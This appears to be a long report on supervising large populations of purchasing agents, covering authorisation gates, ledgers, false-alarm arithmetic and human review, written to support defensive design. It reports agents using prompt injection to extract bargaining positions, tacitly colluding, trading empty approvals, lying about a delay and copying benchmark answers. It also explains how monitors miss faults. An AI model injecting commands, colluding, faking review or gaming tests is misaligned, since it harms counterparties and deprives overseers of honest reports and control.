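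Newer work suggests that larger models also break promises. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) concludes that agents violate contracts when it is convenient and negotiate less valuable contracts than a simple program that concedes step by step. Forbidding violations outright, or having the agents deal with each other repeatedly, reduced violations but often eliminated much of the value.

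The next step is to let agents devise the rules as well as the terms. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, funded Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa to study whether agents can design, negotiate and follow their own protocols. In ARIA's interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that two agents that did not trust each other agreed on useful contracts, wrote them as programs and put them on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. The team now wants to extend this to groups of up to a thousand agents. The interview gives no success rates, so the result shows only that this is possible.

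Marro values such a contract because nobody can undermine it. For a supervisor this is also its main drawback, because the person responsible cannot stop a badly written term from executing. The company would do better to keep its agents' contracts in its own register, where software enforces the terms but the supervisor can suspend them. These contracts can include any limit that the register can check. For instance, a contract can cancel the remaining deliveries once a supplier reaches $250,000 in a day. An agent then gains nothing by breaking the written terms, though it can still exploit whatever they leave out.

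### Counting messages

The procedures differ greatly in traffic. The table assumes that the company's agents used the same one for all 20 million daily deals.

| Procedure | Messages per deal | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|
| Contract net, announced to the whole population | about 1 million | 20 trillion |
| Contract net, announced to ten agents | up to 22 | 440 million |
| Sealed auction with ten bidders | 30 | 600 million |
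| Bargaining between two agents | up to 12 | 240 million |
| Bargaining, then a contract that both sides confirm | up to 16 | 320 million |

Computer scientists usually describe such traffic by how it grows with the number of agents, *n*. If every agent writes to every other, the number of messages grows with *n*², so a million agents send a trillion messages and each has to read a million. If the agents pass information through a well-organised hierarchy, the number can grow with *n* log *n*, which gives about 20 million messages, or 20 per agent. If each agent sends only one message, the total is a million. DICE expects its researchers to get from the first rate to the last as the programme proceeds. If reading a message takes a hundredth of a cent's worth of computing, one round costs $100 million at the first rate, $2,000 at the second and $100 at the third.

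All-to-all bargaining takes too much communication however the messages are encoded, so each agent has to bargain with only a few others. It loses little if it picks the right ones. Two agents have something to offer each other only if the actions of one change what the other can get or must pay. An agent buying paper and one buying bolts from a different supplier have nothing to negotiate. Two agents that want the same supplier's last pallet have a conflict to resolve, and two that could combine their orders for a discount have a reason to cooperate. A million agents form about 500 billion pairs, but if each agent affects ten others, only five million pairs matter. At four messages a pair, they need 20 million messages.

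Some effects are spread across too many agents to bargain over. For example, every agent that uses computing capacity leaves slightly less for the rest, and an internal price handles that better. Bargaining suits cases where a few agents strongly affect one another. To find these cases, the company can keep a register of open orders by part and supplier, so that an agent can look up who else wants the same thing. These bargains may still hurt someone outside them, as when two agents settle a dispute by moving their orders to a third agent's supplier. The owners of the system-wide limits have to catch that kind of harm.

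Fewer counterparts may also mean better choices. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market for Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, message the businesses' agents, and pay. In the largest restaurant market, with 100 customers and 300 businesses, they raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. The customers' total benefit, meaning the value of their orders minus the price, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that irrelevant conversations filled the agents' working memory and made a poor offer more likely to arrive early. All three models have successors that handle long inputs better, but sending each agent only relevant offers still makes the task easier for any model.

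### How language models bargain

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment, a contest in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with friendly instructions reached agreement more often, which earned them more points overall in the lease and job negotiations. When they reached a deal, however, friendly agents got less and domineering ones got more. The overall winner's agent prepared at length before the first offer, working out its goals, its price range and the other side's likely priorities.

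This favours friendly agents for the company's small purchases, where losing a deal costs more than paying an extra cent or two. But the effect of style may not carry over to stronger models. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees for a week without asking the owners to approve anything. In the market whose deals were carried out, they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some owners had asked their agents to bargain hard, but after adjusting for those sellers' higher asking prices, Anthropic found that this made no significant difference to the prices paid or received.

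#### Manipulation

The agent that claimed the most value in Vaccaro's contest cheated by hiding commands in its messages that got the other agent to reveal its bargaining position, a technique called *prompt injection*. It then pressed for exactly the amount revealed. Other agents rated it among the least pleasant to deal with, which kept it from winning the overall prize, but such ratings need not deter a seller that meets each buyer only once.

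Bansal and colleagues tested similar attacks by planting false awards, invented reviews and fake system commands in the descriptions of businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, while the fake commands often diverted all payments from agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models. Better models help, but the company shouldn't rely on them alone. Its agents can exchange offers in fixed fields for price, quantity and date, which cannot carry commands. If an agent must read free text, separate software can hold its highest acceptable price and answer only yes or no to each offer, so the agent never has the number and cannot leak it.

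#### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, the agents mostly bought from whichever business replied first. The first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and the third hardly ever won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of a quick reply at ten to thirty times, which would reward suppliers for fast servers over good prices. The contract net already offers a remedy, because its task announcements carry a deadline. If software collects the bids until then and shows them to the agent together in random order, a faster reply gives no advantage. The manager then cannot award a task before the deadline.

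#### Exceeding the mandate

Few experiments measure how often a negotiating agent agrees to more than its owner allowed. The nearest case in *Magentic Marketplace* is the open model Qwen3-14b, which sometimes made too many purchases with no evident criteria for choosing. The problems in Project Deal were milder. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another, while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, falsely blamed a late reply on a move to a new home. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that training models to be agreeable also makes them concede too early.

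De Avila-Armenta and colleagues built limits into the rules of their freight market. Each agent had a fixed range of legal prices and could not withdraw a concession, and an offer that broke either rule forfeited the negotiation. This holds an agent to its price limits whatever the model does, but a one-digit error can also forfeit a negotiation. Albayaydh and Zhao instead put a checker between the agents that inspects each message before delivery and can have faulty ones repaired. Agents conversing freely reached agreement in about 97% of trials with one model and 93% with the other, and structured rules raised both to 100%. With 30 trials in each condition, these differences amount to one or two failures, and 30 successes out of 30 are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. Checking each message also doesn't ensure that the final agreement is sound, so the agreement needs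 a separate check before it takes effect.

#### Stronger and weaker models

In two of Project Deal's four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when prices averaged about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. The people with weaker agents did not notice, rating the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, against 4.05 for those with Opus.

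These were colleagues trading used goods, so the figures are only a rough guide. But if outside suppliers had a similar advantage of about 12% over the company's agents, the company would lose up to $120,000 on a daily budget of $1 million. The supervisor would see nothing wrong in any single deal, but could find the loss by comparing prices with an outside benchmark. When agents inside the company use different models, scarce goods go to the best bargainer rather than to the agent with the greatest need. Giving both sides the same model fixes that, as does replacing the haggling with an auction or a fixed price, where eloquence gives no advantage.

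Conventional negotiating programs are sometimes a better choice than a stronger language model. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues compared nine open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, with conventional programs. Against the two strongest programs, one that calculates the offer with the best expected value and one trained to imitate good offers, the models lost 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One model lost mainly because its answers, generated on a single graphics processor, took longer than the 90-second limit. Today's leading models are far more capable and would probably do better, but they would still be expensive for small deals. If each of an agent's six turns costs a tenth of a cent, the negotiation adds 12% to a five-cent purchase. The company can use conventional programs to haggle over price alone and keep language models for deals whose terms somebody has to read.

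#### Tacit collusion

Agents can keep prices away from the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Yao and colleagues, whose agents learned to underbid for shared capacity, got a similar result in a game where agents chose quantities and the price rose with the total. When several rounds remained, the agents jointly limited their quantities and wrote at length about fairness in their reasoning. They became less willing to cooperate as the last round approached, and almost stopped cooperating as soon as another agent took more than expected.

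The company can change each of these conditions. Its agents can use a new identifier each time they deal with a supplier, so that neither side can reward or punish the other later. They can keep losing bids secret, as with bids for capacity, so that suppliers' agents never learn what their rivals bid. The company can also vary which suppliers it invites, which makes it harder for any group to settle into a pattern.

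These measures also remove the repeated dealing that made agents keep their contracts more often. A company that relies on its agents' reputations therefore has to choose between broken contracts and collusive prices. If software enforces the contracts instead, the company can keep changing which agents deal with each other, because they no longer need to remember how past partners behaved.

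## Checking each agreement before it takes effect

The company should treat an agreement between agents as a proposal, because agreeing does not give them permission to carry it out. The agreement must first pass the *gate*, a separate authority outside the agents that checks each action before it takes effect.

### Bargaining, then authorisation

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) applies this principle to corporate computer systems in a design called AAM/5C (Autonomic Architecture Model / 5 Capabilities), which has two control loops. In the horizontal loop, each agent bargains only with the agents it directly depends on, and suspends the action if they cannot agree. In the vertical loop, a policy engine checks the agreed action against rules that people have written and signed, and refuses any action that breaks them.

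The vertical loop gives agents permission to act, which an agreement between them cannot do. The design also needs the horizontal loop, because permitted actions can still work against each other. In one of Goujon's examples, a program mistakes a rush of customers for an attack and holds back their traffic. A second program sees the traffic fall and shuts down servers. The first program then releases the waiting customers onto the remaining servers. A gate that checked each step separately would allow all of them. Goujon requires the affected agents to agree before any critical action. For less critical actions, an agent may reverse its last decision only if the reversal brings a minimum improvement.

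Goujon also divides authorisation among three components. One decides, another issues a single-use permit tied to that decision, and a third checks the permit just before the action. No agent can issue or renew its own permit, so someone who takes over a purchasing agent can propose agreements but can't authorise them. Goujon acknowledges that taking over the component that decides would still defeat the system. Taking over a component that supplies its facts would too. The book is conceptual and contains no measurements, and its figure of half a second for 95% of authorisations is a design target.

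### Through the gate

Suppose two of the purchasing company's agents each need 100 labels. Separately they would pay 6 cents each, but a supplier will sell them 200 for 10 cents. They agree that agent A will order the labels and that each will pay 5 cents. The gate then takes these steps:

1. It verifies both agents' signatures and looks up their mandates in the company's own records. Each may buy packaging for up to 10 cents a deal. If A's message adds that the supervisor has approved more, the gate ignores it.
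2. It confirms that what the agents read is still current. While they bargained, the supplier may have raised its price, or another agent may have ordered labels for the same warehouse. The proposal lists the version number of every fact it relies on, and the gate sends it back if any number has changed.
3. It tests the limits that one deal can break by itself, such as the ban on certain suppliers.
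4. It reserves 5 cents from each agent's share and 10 cents from the supplier's daily allowance. If one reservation fails, it cancels the others and refuses the deal.
5. It writes its decision to a log and places the order itself, on exactly the terms it has checked.
6. It records the supplier's answer, then deducts the money or releases it.

The facts in step 2 should not come from the agents negotiating the deal. A policy engine always gives the same verdict on the same input, so an agent that falsifies the input gets what Goujon calls "a deterministic and false verdict". The gate should take the price from the supplier's signed offer and the stock level from the warehouse.

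The gate places the order itself because agent A could otherwise get approval for 200 labels and then order 2,000. Goujon's guarantee assumes that the system carries out exactly what the gate verified and that no agent can bypass the gate. An agent that knows a company card number could bypass it by ordering directly, so the agents should not have payment details.

The gate writes the log entry before it places the order for a similar reason. If it crashed after ordering but before writing, the company would owe money for a purchase it had no record of. When the gate writes first, the worst outcome is an entry with no recorded answer, which the gate can check with the supplier by order number. Goujon counts a failed log entry as a refusal. Each order number also works only once, so a message that the network delivers twice does not buy the labels twice.

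Some limits need to be checked after the gate. Besanson checks hard limits before or during the action, and softer ones, such as spending over a period, during or after it. In 50 runs of a synthetic purchasing simulation, no violation of a hard limit got through as long as the rules judged every action exactly. When Besanson made the rules err or the enforcement fail some of the time, more violations got through as those errors increased. The perfect score depends on assuming exact rules, so the result with errors is more useful to the company, whose rules will sometimes be wrong.

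### Checking and counting in one step

When a limit applies to a total, checking the total and reserving the new amount must be a single operation. Otherwise, other deals can be checked against the same total before the new amount is reserved, and together they can exceed the limit. The ledger, which holds the totals, therefore receives one instruction to add 10 cents to this supplier's total if the result stays within $250,000, and otherwise to refuse.

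The possible overshoot is the number of deals in that gap times their size. At 231 deals a second, a gap of a tenth of a second holds about 23 deals. At five cents each, they are worth a little over a dollar, which is harmless. If the agents instead relied on a total they had read at the start of a two-minute negotiation, the gap would hold 27,800 deals worth about $1,390. With deals of $500, even a gap of a tenth of a second would put more than $11,000 at risk.

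One ledger can probably keep up. Each deal needs two updates, one to reserve the money and one to settle, which comes to 463 updates a second. Bailis and colleagues estimated that two servers in one data centre that agree on every transaction could handle up to 1,125 transactions a second. At that speed the ledger could serve about 2.4 million agents. If the supervisor had to approve every deal, 12 agents would fill the working day.

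The ledger falls behind when too many deals happen at once. If suppliers trade only during an eight-hour day, the company needs 1,389 updates a second. A ledger that manages 1,125 would finish the day's work almost two hours after the suppliers had closed, so the company would have to split it. The company may also want to split the ledger if it operates in distant places, because updates are far slower when copies across a continent must agree.

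Splitting the ledger by supplier takes the least coordination, with each supplier's total kept on one ledger. A deal that also draws on a total held elsewhere needs two ledgers. The gate reserves the money on one, tries to reserve it on the other, and releases the first reservation if the second fails. This takes extra messages, and a crash between the two steps leaves the money reserved until the reservation expires.

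Splitting a single popular supplier's total across several ledgers has greater drawbacks. Suppose ten ledgers each hold $25,000 of the supplier's $250,000 allowance, and agents want to spend exactly $250,000. If 15% of the orders by value reach one ledger, it has to refuse $12,500 of them, even though the other ledgers have $12,500 left between them. The ledgers can move allowance among themselves, as agents do with shares, but this requires forecasts and more messages.

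### Authority that narrows as agents delegate

The labels went through a gate that had access to both agents' mandates. The agent at the gate is often working for another agent, which may be working for a third. Besanson proposes *authority intersection*, under which an agent acting for another may do only what both are allowed to do. Any restriction on an agent also applies to the agents it delegates to.

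| | May buy | Most per deal | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's mandate | packaging, tools, stationery | $2 | Friday |
| What the coordinator hands over | packaging, tools | $1 | Thursday |
| Buyer's own mandate | packaging, electronics | $5 | Wednesday |
| What the buyer may do on this task | packaging | $1 | Wednesday |

Without this rule, the coordinator could get around its $2 ceiling, even if neither agent intended harm, by asking the buyer to make a $5 purchase, which the buyer's mandate allows. Security engineers call a program that misuses its powers on another's behalf a *confused deputy*, and Goujon lists it among the main threats to systems of this kind. The remedy there is to verify authority at its source. Each request carries the whole chain of grants, starting from the supervisor, and the gate computes their intersection itself instead of relying on the last agent's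 account of it.

Intersection does not protect a budget, because ten buyers can each have the same $1 ceiling and together spend $10. The coordinator also has to divide its money among them, as in Ye and Tan's contracts.

Besanson would also record the chain in the log, as a tree that links each action to the agent that asked for it. When a supplier complains about an order, the company can then trace the order back to the person who gave the original permission. With a million agents, the company can't tell who was responsible if the log records only the last agent.

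### Refusing when nobody can answer

When the gate refers a deal that the rules don't settle, the supervisor will sometimes not answer in time, so the system has to treat silence as either a yes or a no. When the company's supervisor receives 24 questions an hour, the waiting-time model predicts that 37% of the answers will take more than ten minutes. With a ten-minute limit, about 71 deals a day get no timely answer. If silence means yes, all 71 go through unreviewed, although the gate flagged them as doubtful, and the number rises as the supervisor becomes more overloaded. If silence means no, the company loses some good purchases, most of them small.

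A third option is to let the deal through and review it later, but only within the reversibility window. The gate can often predict that an answer will come too late. If six questions are already waiting and each takes two minutes, an answer cannot arrive within ten minutes, so the gate should refuse at once and let the agent look for another supplier.

The same default applies when the gate lacks information. In Goujon's design, it refuses if any check fails or if its list of withdrawn permissions is older than a fixed limit, since an agent might have lost its mandate after the list was last updated.

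Refusing an agreement is sometimes the more harmful choice, since a hospital supplier that fails to reorder a medicine may do more harm than one that overpays for it. For such cases Goujon provides what the book calls a capability envelope, a permission that the policy engine grants in advance, with a quota and an expiry date. The gate can check it without contacting anyone. For example, the supervisor could allow any agent to buy up to two days' stock of listed medicines from approved suppliers when no answer comes. Somebody has to identify these cases in advance, because the gate will refuse any that were missed.

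### Approvals that agents give one another

Having a second agent approve each deal would save the supervisor's limited time, but it can fail, as Hugging Face's PyBot experiment of November 2026 shows. The agents exchanged about 175,000 messages and merged about 8,500 changes. Limits enforced from outside held better than instructions, as they did in the TeamBench trials, but agents also exchanged approvals that satisfied the approval rule without any real review.

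A gate can verify that an approval exists and who signed it, but not that the signer read anything. A person could not have done the missing reviews either, since 8,500 changes at two minutes each would take 35 working days.

The company can make empty approvals harder to trade by having the gate choose each reviewer at random from agents that have no dealings with the proposer, so that neither can return the favour. The gate can also ask the reviewer to report the result of a check instead of just approving or rejecting the proposal. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* covers a study in which 936 agents did research for twelve weeks and criticised each other's work. Reviews based on the text alone overlooked errors in the experimental code, and running the code and data caught flaws that those reviews had missed. In purchasing, a reviewer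 could look up the supplier's price independently and report it, and the gate would compare it with the price in the proposal. Reviewers that run on the same model as the proposer may still miss the same errors.

### Fixed rules and checks made by a model

The gate in the labels example uses fixed rules to compare numbers and names. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) tested rules of this kind at the points where one agent hands work to the next. The software compares each handover with a record of what the workflow is authorised to do, without using a language model. In a demonstration, an agent gave a 40% discount where the contract allowed 10%. An unguarded workflow issued the invoice because the arithmetic was correct and the form was complete, but Maat stopped it.

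The main experiment had 522 trials in six simulated workflows, among them insurance claims and hospital triage, with errors planted in the data. The paper's first version reported gains in all six. Elina then found that the scoring software for three of them had counted every early halt as a caught error, and reviewed all 94 halts by hand:

| Reason for the halt | Halts |
|---|---|
| Planted error | 45 |
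| Genuine error that nobody had planted | 13 |
| Justified request for help | 1 |
| False alarm | 35 |

Most of the false alarms came from a setting left over from earlier trials. It switched the checks to their strictest level, which required information in a place the agents had not put it. Others came from rules that did not cover a legitimate case, such as a patient with no allergies, whose empty list was treated as a missing answer. If false alarms count as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with Maat than without it. If only completed runs and justified halts count, five scored 8% to 29% higher with Maat and the sixth scored about the same. Elina has since fixed the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not yet run the trials again.

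Fixed rules cannot catch a false statement that breaks none of them, and they cannot detect that a rule is itself wrong. A supplier's false claim that its labels are waterproof will pass if no rule mentions water. A wrong rule fails the same way every time, so it may refuse thousands of good deals in a morning, but a programmer can then find and fix the cause. Elina advises running new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have stopped. Under Goujon's precaution, one person can tighten a rule immediately, but loosening one takes two signatures, so the company's supervisor would need a colleague to sign too.

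Checking a deal written in ordinary language requires a program that can interpret the text. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and a solver, a program that tests logical conditions. In its example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival if the user flies. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. Software extracts the prices and dates directly where it can, and the model answers narrow questions about the rest. The solver then finds that the $750 total is within the budget but that the hotel starts a day early.

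Across seven agent models and three sets of tests, this method improved on a model judging alone by an average of 16.6%. A small model using it detected deception by agents ten times its size with more than 90% accuracy. However, Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority vote of three leading models, so a method could score well by making the same mistakes as those models. Their most useful result for a gate is that agents that received the solver's findings and tried again went from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds, while feedback from a model alone brought no improvement. When a gate refuses a deal, it should therefore name the condition the deal has broken, unless that would reveal the company's highest price to an outside seller.

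The solver's proof covers only the facts and conditions that the model gives it. If the model misreads the hotel date as 16 March, the solver will prove that the trip is fine. If each deal has ten facts and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would get at least one wrong in about 1% of deals, or 200,000 a day. Many of those errors would not change the verdict, but the gate could not identify the ones that did.

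Calling a model for every deal, at a tenth of a cent per call, would cost $20,000 a day, or 2% of the company's budget, whereas a fixed rule that compares two numbers costs almost nothing. The company can apply fixed rules to every deal and call a model only when a deal contains terms that somebody has to read. The model should be able to reject such a deal but never to approve one that a fixed rule has rejected, so that a seller who fools the model still can't get past the fixed rules.

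Wrong refusals do little harm if the agents deal with them without involving the supervisor. If the gate turned down one good deal in a thousand, the agents would have to replace purchases worth about $1,000 a day, but this would take none of the supervisor's time.

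## Deciding what reaches the supervisor

The gate processes all 20 million deals a day, but the purchasing company's supervisor has time for only 240 decisions. Somebody has to choose which totals to show the supervisor, which events need an answer from a person, which deals to pick at random, and what to leave to *machine overseers*, programs (often models themselves) that watch agents and report on them.

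By the queue model, one person can answer about 96 urgent questions a day and still be late for only one in twenty. The company could divide the day like this:

| Work | Decisions a day | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the totals | 4 | Until the next hour |
| Answering urgent escalations | 96 | No |
| Reading ranked groups of alarms | 60 | Until the evening |
| Auditing deals picked at random | 60 | Yes |
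| Tracing claims in summaries back to the records | 20 | Yes |

Nobody has tested this way of dividing the supervisor's time, and a company with riskier purchases would divide it differently. It sets aside no time for reading alarms one by one, because nearly all alarms about rare faults are false.

### Totals, and what no single record contains

Software can add up 20 million amounts exactly, so the supervisor only has to read the totals. The display should include every quantity that has a limit: total spending, the backlog for computing capacity, and the largest suppliers' shares. It should also show a few numbers about the oversight itself, such as how many deals the gate blocked and how many questions expired unanswered. Each number should appear beside its usual value for that hour, because spending of $600,000 that is normal at 2:30 p.m. would be alarming at 9 a.m.

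Totals also reveal faults too small to notice in any one deal. Suppose 100,000 agents each buy three times a day from a supplier that charges a cent too much each time, which costs the company $3,000 a day. If ordinary prices vary by about two cents, none of these deals looks odd. But the average of 300,000 deals varies by chance by less than a hundredth of a cent, so the extra cent is unmistakable.

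Coordination can go unnoticed for the same reason. Suppose four sellers' agents take turns winning 20 of the company's orders. Every bid, winning or losing, is plausible, so someone who read any one of the 20 records would find nothing, however carefully they read it. The evidence is the order of the winners. If the four were equally likely to win each time, the chance that the order of the first four awards would repeat through the next 16 would be about one in four billion.

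To find such patterns, software has to connect records. Alqithami's simulated system links each event to earlier events that help predict it, and raises an alarm when the pattern of behaviour shifts. When a tenth of the agents were hostile, the agent it ranked as most responsible was the right one 97% of the time. But hostile agents that know the threshold can try to stay just below it. In an open population, the company also lacks half of the records. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, warn that failures between agents can be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

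Models used to review the records can also fail. After about 1,200 OpenAI test agents coordinated without authorisation in July 2026, investigators used AI tools to read the records, but the tools sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose 20 of the day's 20 million deals are bad in a way that the gate's rules don't cover. A detector that catches 90% of the bad deals and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones would flag 18 bad deals and about 20,000 good ones.

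| | Bad deals | Good deals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | about 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 19,980,000 |
| Total | 20 | 19,999,980 |

Only one alarm in 1,112 is true. A supervisor who spent all day reading these alarms, at 240 a day, could expect to see a true one about every five days. Catching all 20 bad deals instead of 18 would only shorten the average wait from 4.6 days to 4.2, because the wait depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms.

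A test of the detector would not reveal this, because if half of the test cases were bad, 99.9% of its alarms would be right. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more faults than occur in real use, so the usual scores reveal little about how a detector will perform there. Security teams have known this problem for decades as the base-rate fallacy. In one large operation, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), only about 0.01% of daily alerts were connected to a real attack. The share for the company's detector is nine times higher.

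To send the supervisor no more than 240 alarms a day, the detector can flag at most one in 83,333 good deals. Raising its threshold makes it flag fewer good deals but miss more bad ones. Some detectors can't reach the required rate at any threshold. If two in 100,000 good deals get the highest possible score, for example, even the strictest threshold flags 400 good deals a day.

A detector can perform worse when given more to read. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models that check other models' work. Giving them a detailed account of how the work was done cut the share of errors they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised the share of good work they flagged from 39% to 60%. When half of the items are flawed, the detailed account is worth including only if a missed error does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. When one deal in a million is bad, that threshold rises to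 15 million times. A simpler change, labeling each piece of evidence with the option it concerned, cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

Supervisors also make mistakes when they review alarms. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced security analysts catch 85–90% of true alerts and dismiss 70–80% of false ones. At those rates, a supervisor who read 240 of the company's alarms a day would wrongly reject about 60 good deals daily and correctly reject a bad one about once a week.

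### Ranking and grouping

Twenty bad deals that lose five cents each cost the company a dollar, so it doesn't need to find every one. It has good reason to look for bad deals that are large, hard to undo or part of a series. The supervisor should therefore get a list of cases ranked worst first, rather than alerts that all have the same priority.

The best evidence for ranking comes from public health. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how a research group at Carnegie Mellon University checks up to five million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. The group's earlier system produced thousands of alerts a day. Reviewers gave up on them and looked at whatever the news suggested, partly because they couldn't tell whether a list of unimportant alerts meant a calm day or a badly set threshold. The new system ranks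 data points by how far they depart from expected values, and reviewers work down the list until the cases no longer matter. In a three-month trial, they worked 54 times as efficiently as before. Other organisations should expect a smaller gain, because the group had only three reviewers and the comparison is with a system whose alerts they had already stopped using.

Officials worried that ranking by size would keep small regions from ever reaching the top of the list, because older methods had penalised small counts. A company that ranks by dollars would likewise overlook a rule that cheats its smallest suppliers. To avoid this, it can reserve part of the list for the worst case in each region or category.

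Grouping saves more time than ranking when many alarms have one cause. If a supplier changes its price format and a rule misreads 9,000 offers, the supervisor should see one entry with a count and a few examples. Joshi and colleagues warn that grouping can also hide things, because nobody knows in advance which feature to group by. If the 18 true alarms sit in a group of 5,000 harmless ones, three examples will almost certainly include none of them.

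One remedy is to look for what distinguishes one set of agents from another. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool that does this in four steps:

1. A model describes each action in general terms, leaving out details of the particular task.
2. Software places similar descriptions close together on a map.
3. It marks the areas where one group of agents is much more common than the others.
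4. A person clicks on points in those areas, reads the original actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

On a programming test called Commit0, the marked area for one model contained searches through a project's old versions, from which the model had been copying answers. After the maintainers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Across three tests, reviewers who followed the tool's order reached a confirmed problem within about four actions, while random sampling required 6 to 23 times as much reading. A leading model saw a similar search on another test and labeled it routine until the researchers told it what to look for.

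The company could compare this week's deals with last week's, or agents on a new model with agents on the old one. The method can't find a fault that every group shares. The faults in these tests were also much more common than one in a million. In one test, 2% of a model's actions were suspicious lookups.

### Which events deserve an interruption

An escalation interrupts the supervisor's other work, so it should concern a decision that can't wait and that no rule settles. A deal that the company can cancel until evening belongs on the ranked list instead. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, suggests weighing the likely consequence, whether anyone can reverse it, how new the situation is, and whether the overseers disagree.

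An agent's uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which cases need the supervisor. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a layered system of medical agents often asked for a human even when the agents were more than 90% confident, because the case was risky. An agent's outward behavior can help too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers rarely watch their agents at work, and notice trouble from cues such as an unusually long run. Software can check a million agents for the same cues, and could flag a negotiation that has gone on for an hour when most take two minutes.

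Jarmak proposes that each escalation include the stakes, a question the supervisor can answer in one line, the options, a recommended option and the reason the system couldn't decide. Recommending an option can encourage automation bias. Jarmak describes an experiment with 199 people in which making them think before they accepted an answer reduced this bias, although they disliked having to do so. The company can keep the recommendation and reduce the bias by showing the supervisor the evidence and options first, and the recommendation only after the supervisor has answered.

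### Random auditing

The methods so far depend on somebody having an idea of what a fault looks like. Random sampling doesn't, so the company needs some, but it is weak at finding rare faults. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean samples one can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3/*n*. If the supervisor audits 240 random deals and all are clean, the true rate is therefore probably below 1.25%. At 20 million deals a day, that could still mean almost 250,000 faulty ones.

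The range narrows slowly as clean audits accumulate. After a month of 240 clean audits a day, the upper bound on the share of bad deals is 0.06%, or about 12,000 bad deals a day. To show that fewer than one deal in a million is bad, the supervisor would need three million clean audits, which would take 50 years. If 20 deals a day are bad, a supervisor auditing 240 at random would find one about every 17 years. Bad deals are 900 times as common among the poor detector's alarms as in a random sample.

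Audits do better at measuring common faults. If 1% of deals were bad, a sample of 240 would have a 91% chance of including at least one. Audits also find harm hidden by a successful result. The agent that removed strangers from a Pilates waiting list had met its goal, so a system that examined only failures would never have shown it to anyone.

The company can make its samples more useful in two ways. It can give every dollar, rather than every deal, an equal chance of selection, so that larger purchases come up more often. If 240 samples are then all clean, probably less than 1.25% of the money, or $12,500 a day, goes to bad deals. The company can also follow Jarmak's advice to sample deals that no overseer flagged, especially where the overseers are likely to fail, and then correct for the uneven selection. Suppose half of 60 audits go to new suppliers, which account for 1% of deals. If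 three of those 30 deals are bad and the other 30 audits find nothing wrong, the best estimate for the whole company is 10% of 1%, or one deal in 1,000. Dividing three by 60 would give 5%, which is 50 times too high.

### What to leave to machine overseers

Machine overseers can read every record, so the supervisor adds something only on the records they judge poorly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by having people and a model judge whether 1,918 sentences were true. The model alone was right 87.7% of the time and groups of people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Sending people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they also saw the search results and quotations the model had found. Showing them the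 model's verdict and confidence made them rely on the model too much.

Later tests found smaller gains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reported a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried 260 combinations of methods and data on 3,957 items, such as unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Even with the best routing rule for each, combining people and the model scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. There was a lot of room for improvement, since people were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of all the items, but the model's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were. Given one right and one wrong answer, confidence was higher for the right one only 73% of the time for one model and 68% for another, where guessing would give 50%.

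Having people review fewer cases helps when something reliably marks the cases an overseer gets wrong. Jarmak reports that in Kale and colleagues' tests of covert misbehaviour, sending people selected cases caught about 15% more of it than having them review everything, at the same rate of false alarms. The company can check whether its overseers' confidence is useful by comparing it with the results of its random audits.

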